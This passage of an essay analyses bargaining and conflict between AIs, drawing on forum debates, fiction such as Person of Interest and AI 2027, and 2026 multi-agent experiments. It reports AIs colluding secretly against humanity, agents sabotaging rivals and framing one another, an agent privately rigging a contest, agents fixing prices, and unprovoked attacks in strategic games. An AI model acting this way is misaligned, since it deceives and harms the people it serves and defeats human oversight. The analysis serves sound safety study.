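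The scenarios let the model choose only between giving in and refusing, so they don't show how it would handle long negotiations. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Forbidding an AI to change its goals is normally a sensible precaution, but it could prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal later.

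A surrogate goal, such as preventing money from being burned, can protect an agent from a rival that threatens harm only to get something else. It does not protect against a rival that wants the harm itself, because that rival has no interest in burning money.

### Could the two agents merge?

Participants in a debate on the online forum LessWrong considered a more drastic solution. They imagined a friendly AI, which wants what is good for people, meeting a paperclip maximiser, which cares only about making paperclips. One participant argued that if both were sufficiently rational, they would merge into a single AI that pursued a weighted sum of their goals. Some fiction calls this a value handshake. The two would agree on a design, build the new AI where both could watch, gradually transfer their resources to it and then shut themselves down.

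Another participant asked why the friendly AI should merge with an opponent that it could simply turn off. The reply was that it should turn off the paperclip maximiser if it could do so without any loss. If war would destroy an amount *X* of resources, though, the friendly AI would do better to merge and let the new AI spend *X*/2 on paperclips. For example, if the friendly AI were certain to win but war would destroy 0.2 of all resources, fighting would leave it with 0.8, while merging would leave 0.9 for its goals and 0.1 for paperclips.

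The sceptic objected that this rewards arming, because the paperclip maximiser can get more by making war more destructive. The first participant answered that it wouldn't need to arm, since both sides would foresee the possibility and allow for it when they bargained. Suppose the paperclip maximiser could spend 0.05 on weapons that raised the damage from war to 0.3. That would leave only 0.95 to divide, with 0.15 going to paperclips and 0.8 to the friendly AI's goals. If the two agreed beforehand to give paperclips between 0.15 and 0.2, both would do better, and nobody would build the weapons.

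This answers the worry about waste but not the one about rewards. The paperclip maximiser still gets at least 0.15 instead of 0.1 because it could have armed, so an AI that expects to bargain has reason to acquire that ability before it meets its rival. If the weapons would do more damage, the friendly AI would gain by attacking before they were ready, as in the problem of preventive war.

The participants also disagreed about hidden information. An AI that demands a larger share because of a secret advantage has the same difficulty as Japan in 1904, since proving the claim might destroy the advantage. The defender of merging proposed that the two AIs agree on a procedure for checking the claim, with the other AI committing in advance to concede more if the check succeeds. A critic replied that each side would have to reveal its own secrets to prove its commitment was genuine. They would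 also need a neutral arbiter with control over all the relevant resources, so they would almost have to merge before they could begin to bargain. Even admitting that a secret advantage exists reveals something, and the secret might be a way of cheating on commitments.

The defender conceded that bargaining between AIs is a very hard problem about which we know almost nothing, but argued that agents with a common interest in avoiding war should find a way to avoid it. The critics have the stronger case when the AIs can't inspect each other, because the AIs can know that a better outcome exists without knowing how to reach it safely. The defender's position would be much more plausible if each AI could examine the other completely.

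Combining the goals is not straightforward either. If each AI values every unit of resources equally, a merged AI that maximises a weighted sum will devote everything to the goal with the greater weight. To give paperclips a tenth, the two would have to fix the division in the new AI's design or draw lots. Merging preserves both goals, but it isn't strictly coexistence because both original AIs shut down. An AI that cared about its own survival could reasonably refuse.

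Wei Dai argues in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs will probably be able to merge or otherwise coordinate much more easily than humans can. He says that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not rely on sharing the protection of such laws. Neither could a weaker AI that the others left out of the merger. Wei Dai is replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who had hoped that humans could live safely among far more capable machines if the same laws kept the peace among machines and between machines and people.

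His other conclusion concerns AIs that let humans correct them or shut them down. Such an AI apparently couldn't merge with one that doesn't accept human control, because the combined agent would have to either accept or reject that control. Safety measures could therefore put an AI at a disadvantage against rivals that are free to combine. They could also make it look less willing to coexist than it is, since it might turn down a merger only because its developers had kept the right to change it.

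## What do stories of conflict between AIs show?

No two advanced AIs have ever fought a war for control of the future, so much of what people imagine about one comes from fiction. A story can follow two agents from their first meeting to a settlement or a fight, and show what each knew along the way. But the author chooses the ending, so it helps to look for the assumption behind it in each story.

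### The Machine and Samaritan

In the American television series *Person of Interest*, programmer Harold Finch builds an AI, the Machine, which searches surveillance data for signs of coming terrorist attacks and murders. A private intelligence company then activates a rival AI, Samaritan, which wins the government's support and drives the Machine's few human helpers into hiding. Person of Interest Wiki's *The Cold War* recounts how the two AIs first speak directly in the fourth season, each through a human. To get the meeting, Samaritan rids New York of crime for a day. When the Machine doesn't respond, Samaritan causes chaos instead, partly by revealing the names of people in witness protection.

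Gizmodo's *The Most Terrible Revelation In Last Night’s Person Of Interest* describes a conversation between two AIs, Samaritan and the Machine. Samaritan says that when it first became aware, it learned that the Machine had tried to kill it. The Machine replies that Samaritan doesn't deserve to be in this world because it lacks a moral code. Samaritan thinks people need a firm hand, but it doesn't want to wipe them out because it believes both AIs need the information people generate. The Machine thinks the world should belong to humanity. When Samaritan asks whether the Machine knows it can't win, the Machine says yes. In TVLine's *Person Of Interest Recap*, Samaritan also asks whether the Machine will give its life to save its human agents. The Machine answers only that they share its beliefs.

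Neither AI offers coexistence. Samaritan's terms would spare the Machine's helpers but leave the Machine with nothing, so Samaritan learns little from the refusal about whether the Machine would accept a share. The Machine talks much like an implacable rival, and Samaritan has reason to believe it. Person of Interest Wiki's *Death Benefit* summarises an earlier episode in which the Machine sends its helpers to a congressman whose vote could bring Samaritan online, and they conclude that it wants them to kill him.

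Samaritan's motives are harder to judge. A reviewer at Gizmodo thought it was scared of the Machine, since it had a whole anti-virus company look for traces of the Machine's code. io9's *Forget Skynet* notes that it tried to build a rapport with the Machine before deciding to destroy it. A fearful AI might do both, but so might an ambitious one removing a rival. The day without crime is weak evidence too, because it required little of Samaritan and an AI with any intentions could have arranged it. The A.V. Club's *Person Of Interest* treats it as manipulation.

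The Machine and Samaritan could have bargained over Samaritan's powers one at a time, although neither suggests it and the dispute looks indivisible because people can't be both free and under Samaritan's control. During its demonstration, Samaritan killed guilty people without trial and also improved the train service. The Machine had strong reasons to oppose the killings but hardly any to oppose the better train service.

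### Was the Machine's restraint a mistake?

Finch refuses to let his friends kill the congressman, who then helps get Samaritan approved. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Root, who speaks for the Machine at the later meeting, tells the others that they lost their chance to stop Samaritan when they let the congressman live.

Root judges the decision by its result. When Finch made it, he knew the killing would be murder, but he couldn't know that it would even delay Samaritan. Samaritan's makers might have found another politician, and the Machine later calculates that Samaritan would have come into being even if the Machine had never existed.

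The restraint comes from Finch's teaching. The blog cathyleaves (2016) quotes the chess lesson in which he tells the Machine that real people are not pieces, and that nobody is worth more than anybody else. This rule limits what the Machine may do to people, but doesn't require it to live alongside Samaritan. In the final episodes, Finch releases a virus that will destroy both AIs (Person of Interest Wiki, *Destruction of Samaritan*). The Machine knows the password and could have released the virus itself, but leaves the choice to him. One copy of Samaritan escapes to a satellite, where a copy of the Machine follows and destroys it.

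Samaritan tries to stop Finch by pointing out that he will kill his own creation, the Machine. TV Tropes' *Recap / Person Of Interest S 05 E 12* quotes the exchange, in which Finch answers that humanity will endure without the Machine, but not under Samaritan. The warning fails because Finch and the Machine both care more about protecting people than about the Machine's survival. An AI that put its own survival first would have far more reason to give in.

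Samaritan's side makes one offer of coexistence, when its human ally Greer proposes that the two AIs rule the world together. But Greer is also using the conversation to find out whether the Machine knows the virus's password, so Finch would have been unwise to trust the offer even if he had liked it.

The Machine's restraint towards bystanders was a sound policy because an AI willing to kill a stranger whenever its forecasts favour it gives everyone else a motive to get rid of it. The Machine's victory does not show that the policy was sound. Nor does the loyalty of people who were willing to die for it, since Greer also gives his life for Samaritan, which showed no such restraint. The outcome depends on an AI that keeps to its rule while it is losing, which is rare even within the series. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, Finch made 43 versions, of which one learned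 to care and the rest tried to escape, to kill him or to kill other versions.

### An agreement with an older AI

Scott Alexander's *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a story on Slate Star Codex, is about an AI that takes its own defeat for granted. 9-tsiak wakes up more than two billion years ago and works out within milliseconds that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence in the universe. One even a few days older would have an unbeatable lead and would probably see 9-tsiak as a nuisance. So 9-tsiak plans weapons that could ruin whole regions of space, hoping to get better terms of surrender. Then, instead of waiting, it simulates the oldest superintelligence there could be and starts negotiating with it.

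The simulated "Older Brother" says it is frightened too, because when it woke up it could not know that it was the oldest. It asks 9-tsiak to consider two civilisations a thousand light years apart, each about to build an AI. Neither AI can tell whether the other woke first. Without exchanging messages, each can conclude that both would gain from a rule under which the stronger protects the weaker. They might average their values, or the stronger might leave the weaker alone in its own star system. 9-tsiak agrees.

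Older Brother then demands that 9-tsiak also spare every living species that might one day build an AI, and hide its own engineering to avoid influencing them. Older Brother will destroy any AI that hasn't committed to this. The story ends in 2114, when an AI built by humans tells a man that it is the reason no aliens ever colonised the Earth.

The agreement relies on logical decision theory, since an AI that discovers it is the stronger would otherwise gain nothing by keeping the bargain.

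One of Alexander's readers, aphyer, objected that the story tacitly assumes diminishing returns. If each AI has an even chance of being the stronger, and the stronger takes everything, an AI that values resources linearly has no reason to prefer an equal division to the gamble. It would still prefer the division if fighting destroyed resources. If conquest used up a tenth of them, the gamble would be worth 0.45 of the original total on average, compared with 0.5 for an equal share.

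The agreement also needs both AIs to be unsure which is older. Another reader, Eponymous, noted that an AI born early in the universe's history should think it is probably the oldest. Suppose it is 90 percent sure, and conquest would again use up a tenth of the prize. Without an agreement, it can expect 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, of the prize, compared with 0.5 from an equal division. An agreement that gives the older AI a share *s* is worth 0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) to it, which exceeds 0.81 only when *s* is above about 0.89. That leaves the younger AI at most about 11 percent. Even an AI certain of its strength would concede a tenth to avoid the damage from conquest, so that damage accounts for nearly all of the younger AI's share.

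The demand to spare other species is harder to defend. A reader called suntzuanime suggested committing to murder all younger AIs and the species that might build them, since the murderer would then be the oldest. Chevron replied that such an AI would be doomed if it ever met a more advanced one from farther away. Loquat proposed a subtler policy of making peace with every existing AI and conquering every species that hasn't built one yet, since a species that never builds an AI can't take revenge.

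Older Brother's threat is meant to rule this policy out. If an AI would lose 5 percent of its resources by sparing other species and everything if it were punished, it should spare them when the chance of meeting a stronger AI that punishes offenders is above 5 percent. But Loquat doubted that anyone would carry out the punishment. The punisher's own makers would already have survived, and it would have to risk a war with an AI that had gained many resources through conquest, for the benefit of AIs that don't exist.

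Another problem with the simulation is that Older Brother reasons as he does because 9-tsiak built him. The reader rahien.din suggested that 9-tsiak might be rediscovering ideas from its own programming and mistaking them for universal principles. An agreement with an imagined rival protects 9-tsiak only if real older AIs think this way, and if they don't, 9-tsiak has restrained itself and gained nothing.

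KT raised the case of two AIs with exactly opposite values, and thought it probable because species so often compete for space and resources. But two AIs that both want space and resources can divide them. They have nothing to divide only if each counts the other's every gain as an equal loss, which is much rarer than wanting the same resources.

### What the weaker AI can destroy

Luke Perrin, another reader, argued that the terms depend on what the weaker AI can destroy. Suppose the stronger AI holds 80 star systems and the weaker holds 20. If they fail to agree, the weaker destroys what it can and the stronger takes the rest. Under the Nash bargaining solution, two AIs that value every system equally will equally split the systems that a deal saves from destruction.

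| What the weaker AI can destroy | Stronger AI's systems without a deal | Stronger AI's systems with a deal | Weaker AI's systems with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of its own and 99% of its rival's | 0.8 | 50.4 | 49.6 |
| Only its own | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Perrin reached similar conclusions without the arithmetic. If destruction is easy, the two AIs share almost equally, even though one started with four times as much. If the weaker AI can destroy only its own property, the stronger one can extort some of it. If the weaker AI can destroy nothing, it keeps its systems only until the stronger one arrives.

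Readers disagreed about which row is realistic. Moridinamael thought attack would stay easier than defence, since even humans have hydrogen bombs. EGI answered that powerful lasers could shoot down conventional missiles long before they arrived. Moridinamael replied that constant fire from very fast projectiles would force the stronger AI to keep using energy on defence. If that used up the equivalent of six systems, a deal would leave the weaker AI with three.

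In these examples, highly destructive weapons protect the weaker side. In the lag model of the first and second AIs, quick attacks helped the leader instead. Which side benefits depends on whether the weaker AI can still strike back after an attack. 9-tsiak expects to have thousands of years to build its weapons, whereas a rival that is 51 days behind may have no weapons when the leader attacks.

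### Striking first in the dark forest

The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin begins with the same fear as Alexander and reaches the opposite conclusion. In *The Dark Forest* (2008), the Earth awaits an invasion fleet from the planet Trisolaris, and a sociologist called Luo Ji works out why the universe seems silent. His argument concerns civilisations, but people often apply it to AIs. It goes roughly as follows:

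1. Every civilisation needs above all to survive.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.
3. Two distant civilisations can't establish whether either is peaceful, or whether each believes the other to be, because they are too far apart and too different.
4. A primitive civilisation may advance so quickly that it overtakes its neighbour before a message or a fleet can cross the space between them.
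5. The safe course is therefore to destroy any civilisation as soon as one finds it, and to stay hidden.

Luo Ji compares the universe to a dark forest full of armed hunters who shoot at whatever they see. His third step describes a security dilemma without communication, and his fourth describes a large shift in power. Together, these give even a peaceful civilisation a reason to attack preventively.

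The conclusion also holds only if the attack takes few resources and is nearly impossible to trace. Suppose a stranger left alone has a 2 percent chance of destroying the civilisation that found it. Striking removes that danger, but may reveal the attacker to somebody else. Striking is safer than staying quiet if the chance of a fatal exposure is 1 percent, but not if it is 5 percent. Two AIs on one planet could easily face Luo Ji's problem of fast growth without his problem of distance. They can exchange messages in a fraction of a second, other parties are likely to notice if one of them disappears, and humans or other AIs may be able to trace the attack.

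*The Dark Forest* ends in a standoff rather than annihilation. Luo Ji threatens to broadcast the position of Trisolaris, which would also expose Earth, and the invaders give up their attack. The two civilisations still don't trust each other, but each can now ruin the other. In the sequel, *Death's End*, this peace lasts for decades because the Trisolarans believe Luo Ji would carry out his threat. It collapses minutes after control of the broadcast passes to a gentler person, who they correctly guess won't use it.

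### Rivals that join forces

AIs that governments build to fight each other may prefer to cooperate. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer, Colossus, sole control of its nuclear missiles. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a connection. The two start with simple arithmetic, move on to mathematics that no human knows, and develop a language that their makers can't follow. When the two governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the link, and the computers then act as one and take control of the world.

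Each computer's task is to prevent war, and people are the main obstacle for both. The computers have little to fight about because their goals are so similar. They don't share their governments' hostility, since it was never part of the goals they were given. Anyone who judged Guardian by the Soviet government's conduct would have mistaken a natural partner for an enemy.

*AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, describes a similar settlement between AIs with different goals. In one of its two endings, a leading American AI called Agent-5 and a weaker Chinese AI both secretly pursue aims of their own. A war would leave little for the winner, so they agree that Agent-5 will get most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI a small share. Neither has to trust the other, because together they design a successor, Consensus-1, that wants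 to enforce the bargain. Their governments believe that Consensus-1 is there to keep the peace between the two countries, but it later kills humanity.

This is what the bargaining model would predict. If Agent-5 had a 95 percent chance of winning a war that destroyed half of everything, any deal that gave its rival between 2.5 and 52.5 percent would be better for both than fighting. A small slice is at the bottom of that range. The most important assumption is that each AI can check the new AI's design for hidden loyalties. If Agent-5 were much the better designer, it might slip in a preference for itself that the weaker AI couldn't find. In that case the Chinese AI might be no safer with Consensus-1 than with a promise from Agent-5.

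In the other ending, the American AI is loyal to its makers, but the Chinese AI secretly makes a deal with it and betrays its own government. In both endings the AIs avoid a war with each other, and people on at least one side suffer as a result.

### Nudging AIs to negotiate

Joshua Clymer's story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) ends with most of humanity dead. Peter McCluskey's *Should AIs be Encouraged to Cooperate?* (Bayesian Investor, 2025) traces the disaster mainly to the leading AI's fear of other AIs. The leading AI is the first to become powerful enough to attempt world conquest, and it expects that rivals with somewhat different goals will soon be dangerous. So it attacks preventively when it might have negotiated.

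McCluskey thinks there is less than a 5 percent chance that a leading AI will want to attempt this kind of conquest within ten years, but he still wants developers to make it less likely by nudging their AIs to cooperate with one another. He has in mind an AI that has only a slight lead and can't count on that lead growing. Its goals are mostly in line with human interests, it dislikes risk, and it can't tell whether the next AI will be better or worse for people than it is. Such an AI might choose either conquest or cooperation.

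In the stag hunt, an AI should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that the other side will cooperate is above two thirds, so a nudge could matter when its estimate is close to that threshold. Training that raised the estimate from 0.6 to 0.7 would change the AI's decision, but raising it from 0.2 to 0.3, or from 0.8 to 0.9, would not. McCluskey takes much the same view of his own proposal. He expects that the leading AI will most likely decide it can't win a war or, less probably, see both a clear need for one and a way to win, and the nudge would help only in cases between these two.

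Existing training data includes stories in which an AI assumes that the next AI will be hostile, and McCluskey worries that models will treat this assumption as normal and make it come true. He would add examples of AIs that merge their goals or set up a kind of parliament to represent different values. He would also draw attention to evidence that AIs with similar training data end up with similar goals, so they might give up little by compromising. Developers could also train AIs together in shared environments, or fine-tune them to be warier of conflict and less sure that a hasty attack would work. McCluskey calls these ideas half-baked, and he offers no experiment showing that they would change what an AI does when the stakes are high.

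Some evidence suggests that models differ in how readily they cooperate. McCluskey cites an experiment with the Donor Game in which Claude 3.5 cooperated with other language models much more than Gemini 1.5 or GPT-4o did. Developers have since replaced all three. He also observes that the AIs of early 2025 sounded willing to compromise, often at the expense of their own values, but suspects this reflected a habit of pleasing people.

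His main worry is that AIs that cooperate well with each other might also cooperate against humans, as they do in *Colossus* and *AI 2027*. He thinks a gradual loss of human control, aided by subtle deception, is a bigger danger than a war of conquest. He would like AIs to cooperate with each other in almost every situation except when humans are checking whether an AI is deceiving them, and he expects that exception to be harder to train. He leans towards more cooperation but wants a deeper analysis first. An AI that was generally ready to cooperate could also be exploited by any DefectBot it met, so developers would do better to train it to cooperate only with rivals that also cooperate.

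### What a story can establish

A coherent story can refute the claim that something is impossible. *AI 2027* counters the view that two AIs with incompatible goals are bound to fight, and *The Dark Forest* counters the view that a rational agent would never attack a stranger that had done it no harm. Writing an argument as a story also lets other people look for the premises it needs. Alexander's readers, for example, noticed that his AIs must have diminishing returns or something to lose from war.

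A coherent story may have premises that are almost never true. Alexander and Liu both explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations. Alexander's AIs have agreed to hide from us, while Liu's civilisations hide from one another. We would see no sign of them in either case, so the lack of evidence gives us no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

We also can't learn how common AI wars would be by counting them in fiction, because writers choose stories that will be interesting. Greg Plageman, who created *Person of Interest* with Jonathan Nolan, told io9 that nobody knows whether an AI would have a sense of morality, so they thought it would be interesting to create one that did and another that might not. The show would have lost its central conflict if those two AIs, the Machine and Samaritan, had divided the surveillance feeds between them on the first day.

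Forecasts written as stories are meant to be likely as well as dramatic, but each added event makes the whole sequence less likely, even as it makes the story easier to picture. If a takeover requires five steps, and each has a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 17 percent. We can only check the 70 percent figure for any step by looking at how real AI systems behave.

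## How do present AI agents act when a rival seems hostile?

Several research groups tested this in 2026 with agents built on language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. The agents often mistook a rival's interference for hostility, and many attacked a rival that had done nothing to them. They got on much better when they could make agreements that the experimenters enforced. None of the conflicts involved a rival known to prefer fighting to every possible deal.

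### Three agents with one job

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had already seen agents with conflicting instructions clash in ordinary use, and its Frontier Red Team reproduced the problem in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The team gave three copies of one model the same piece of server software, written in Python, and told each copy to rewrite it in a different programming language. It did not tell any copy about the other two. The team did 120 runs with each model and watched each run for four hours.

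Every model quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the shared machine and made some of the sabotage look like another agent's doing.

The interference was real, but the agents were wrong about the reason for it, so the word "paranoid" in the title of TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* is only partly fair. An agent with different instructions would overwrite their work just as often as a saboteur would, so they could not tell from the overwriting which of the two they faced. The later sabotage was better evidence of hostility, but each agent had helped to provoke it, as happens in a security dilemma.

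By Anthropic's count, about 98 percent of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, meaning that all three agents agreed to a settlement. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, with one agent locking the others out, or never settled. Anthropic counted a run as settled by passivity if all but one agent gave up.

The agents that made peace did so after working out that their rivals were following instructions that conflicted with their own. They left notes explaining what they were trying to do, apologised, removed their hostile code and asked a human to decide. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly". The agents could have exchanged the same information before any of them did damage.

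The figure for truces includes some runs in which the models fought first. Models in the Mythos class often locked the others out before looking for a peaceful solution. In some runs the winner then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce, which was possible only because a lockout can be undone. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can use force sooner.

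### A contest with a biased score

The software could end up in only one language, so the agents were fighting over something close to an indivisible good. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a tournament that compared how well the software performed in each language. This resembles Powell's lottery, with performance in place of chance. Powell worried that the loser would go back to fighting, but in these runs the losers kept their word and let the winner take over.

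The tournament was not entirely fair. An agent working in the language Rust proposed an objective test that it expected Rust to win. It called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" in its private reasoning. In one run, an agent reminded itself not to look as if it was searching for a favourable measure.

The others can accept some bias toward Rust if the contest still leaves them better off than fighting. Suppose each of the three has an equal chance of winning a fight, and fighting would waste a fifth of the prize. A fight is then worth about 27 percent of the prize to each. All three would do better in a contest that gives Rust a 40 percent chance of winning and the others 30 percent each. If the contest gave Rust 60 percent and the others 20 percent each, the other two would do better to fight. An agent offered a procedure that sounds neutral should therefore estimate its own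 chance of winning under it before agreeing.

When the losers conceded, they also abandoned the tasks their users had given them. In another Anthropic experiment, agents competing to sell goods explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and they matched each other's prices to the penny even without one. Both results support McCluskey's worry that AIs that cooperate well with each other may do so at people's expense.

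The runs are good evidence that agents can mistake conflicting instructions for malice, but much weaker evidence that an AI would honour a settlement that required a major sacrifice. The losing agents gave up a programming task, not their existence or their power to pursue other goals, and they could appeal to a human. They were also copies of one model, which probably helped them understand each other once they tried.

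### Attacking a rival that has done nothing

The Claude agents fought after something had interfered with their work. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) studied whether agents attack before anything has happened. In each period, two agents running on the same model chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes for each agent as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with attacking alone as the best, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other agent attacked.

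The agents did not know how many periods there would be, though the program always stopped after ten. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time by adding a third agent, telling the agents that there were ten periods, or letting them post public messages. He ran 20 games for each model under each condition, or 320 in all. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in an attack.

| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Known end | Public messages |
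|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

In the basic game, 51 of the 52 attacks came in the first period. Each agent had to write down its reasons. GPT-5 wrote that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", while Sonnet did nothing in order "to signal cooperation". Chupilkin classified 28 percent of the explanations as precaution or pre-emption and 51 percent as cooperation over an unknown number of periods. These percentages give far more weight to peaceful games, which produced twenty explanations each, compared with two for a game that ended at once. Chupilkin also warns that the explanations were written on request and may not reveal what caused the choices.

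GPT-5's argument covers only the worst case. Suppose the payoffs are the 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, the discount factor is 0.9, and a rival that holds back once will always hold back. Restraint is worth 30 against a peaceful rival and 0 against an attacker, while attacking is worth 5 and 1 respectively. Restraint is better if there is at least a 4 percent chance that the rival is peaceful. But if being attacked while holding back were worth −100, the agent would need to be about 80 percent sure that the rival was peaceful. The prompt gave only a ranking of the payoffs, without specifying whether they added up over time, so the agents could not have made this calculation. An agent that attacked may have treated the game as a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

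Adding a third agent should lead to more attacks even if each agent is no more likely to attack, because there is one more agent that might. If each GPT-5 Mini agent attacks half the time, 75 percent of two-agent games and 87.5 percent of three-agent games will end in an attack. The actual figures were 75 and 95 percent. Sonnet's results are stronger evidence that a third agent changes how agents behave. Sonnet never attacked in two-agent games, so if its behavior had stayed the same, there would have been no attacks in three-agent games either. Instead, 30 percent of those games ended in an attack.

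When the agents knew that the tenth period was the last, all 80 games ended in an attack, 60 of them in the first period. Gemini wrote out the familiar backward-induction argument, reasoning from the last period to the first. With the payoffs above, two agents that both attack in the first period get 1 each, while ten peaceful periods would have given each 30 before discounting.

Allowing public messages seems to have made the agents more peaceful, but perhaps not because of what the messages contained. With messages allowed, 33 of the 34 attacks came in the first period, down from 51 first-period attacks without them, yet agents could not read any messages until later periods. Agents may have held back because they expected to be able to talk, or because the prompt's mention of messages suggested a friendlier game.

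Peace almost always lasted once a game had passed its first period, with or without messages. Some GPT-5 agents used messages to propose that neither side attack without announcing it a period ahead, which would have removed the advantage of surprise. Such promises were not binding, and other GPT-5 agents used messages to announce an immediate attack.

An attack ended the game, so no agent in this experiment had to decide whether to forgive one. The results show how readily models attack a rival unprovoked when told in the prompt that attacking a peaceful rival is the best outcome, but not how much hostility they would tolerate before giving up on a rival.

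### Threats, accidents and deadlines

In a longer simulation, models could respond to threats and back down. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move, and chose a public signal and an action that could differ from it. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

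No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Conflicts escalated faster when both sides had a record of doing what they had signalled, even though this credibility is supposed to make threats effective.

Payne's simulation also included accidents, occasionally replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew about the change. If the chance of this were 5 percent per turn for each side, a game of average length, about 16 turns, would contain at least one accident about four times out of five. An opponent should therefore hesitate to treat one unexpectedly violent act as proof of bad intentions. Yet when one model noticed that its rival's signals and actions did not match, it wrote that this suggested "either deliberate deception or poor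 impulse control" and decided to assume deception.

The simulation may have encouraged such judgements. Payne let a model's memories of ordinary events fade but preserved its memory of any time the rival went far beyond its stated intentions. If the rival did so by accident, the incident would still stay in the record as a betrayal.

Deadlines changed how the models behaved. GPT-5.2 lost all its games against other models when there was no deadline and won 75 percent when there was one. Payne describes it as apparently passive in the open-ended crises, but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it was about to lose. A rival that had seen only the open-ended games would have badly underestimated it. An agent predicting a rival's behaviour should therefore ask whether the rival has ever been close to defeat, since a peaceful record from easier times may not predict how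 it will act when it is losing.

The models' refusal to accommodate their rivals is less alarming than it sounds, because every crisis had a winner. One side knocked out the other in 86 percent of the games, and the final balance between the two sides decided the rest. A model that accepted a stable division would still have lost if its rival came out ahead. The models may have been unwilling to coexist because they earned little credit for it in the game.

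### Agreements that need no trust

Models that attack or defect in these games might still accept an enforceable deal. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CoopEval* with six models and four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points. When cooperation could not be enforced, all the recent models defected almost every time, and only the older GPT-4o often cooperated.

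Tewolde and colleagues then added four arrangements. Under repetition, the same two players met repeatedly and could see what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, players met a new partner each round and saw that partner's recent record. Under mediation, players could let a mediator decide for them according to published rules. Under contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on what each player did. The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

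The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0 is what they would get if everyone defected and 100 if everyone cooperated. The last column shows what happened when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced lower-scoring ones.

| Arrangement | Gain achieved, all six models | Gain after selection |
|---|---|---|
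| None | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, with partners' own records | 32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, with records of partners' partners too | 23 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

A contract can work even if neither side trusts the other. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs are 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects must pay the other player 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1.5, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also yields 1.5, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection. Each player therefore does best by cooperating, whatever it expects the other to do.

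A well-designed mediator offers protection similar to that of a conditional commitment. It could cooperate on both players' behalf if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. An agent that delegates then gets 2 if its rival also delegates. If the rival refuses and defects, the agent gets 1, the same as if it had defected itself, so it loses nothing by making the offer to a rival that may be implacable.

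Reputation did much worse. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had just defected, though some of those partners may have been punishing someone else's defection. Models could check this when they had the fuller records, but they cooperated even less in that case. An agent that defends itself may therefore look hostile to observers, even when they have the information to see that it was retaliating.

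These results are better evidence about self-interested rivals than about hostile ones. Every player was told to maximise its own points, and all of them gained from a good contract. The software enforced every agreement, and players could not attack it or use their winnings to become more powerful.

### Telling agents that they are alike

Without an enforcer, two similar agents may still have a reason to cooperate if each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models reason this way. They told each of nine models how similar it was to its partner in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, from 0 to 100 percent, and took ten answers at each level.

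Six of the nine models always defected when the score was 0 percent and always cooperated when it was 100 percent. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. In the cases Kundu and colleagues examined, it tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker it could not influence, as causal decision theory recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated up to 70 percent of the time when the score was 80 percent, but never when it was 100 percent. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

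The similarity score at which an agent should cooperate depends on what the score means. If a rival with a score of *b* copies the agent's move with probability *b* and defects otherwise, then under *CoopEval*'s payoffs the agent can expect 2*b* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate when *b* is above 1/2. If *b* is instead the chance that both make the same move, as in the earlier calculation for evidential agents, the threshold is 3/4. The six models switched to cooperating at roughly these scores. They seem to have done so mostly out of self-interest, since they rarely expressed concern for the other player's welfare in their written reasons.

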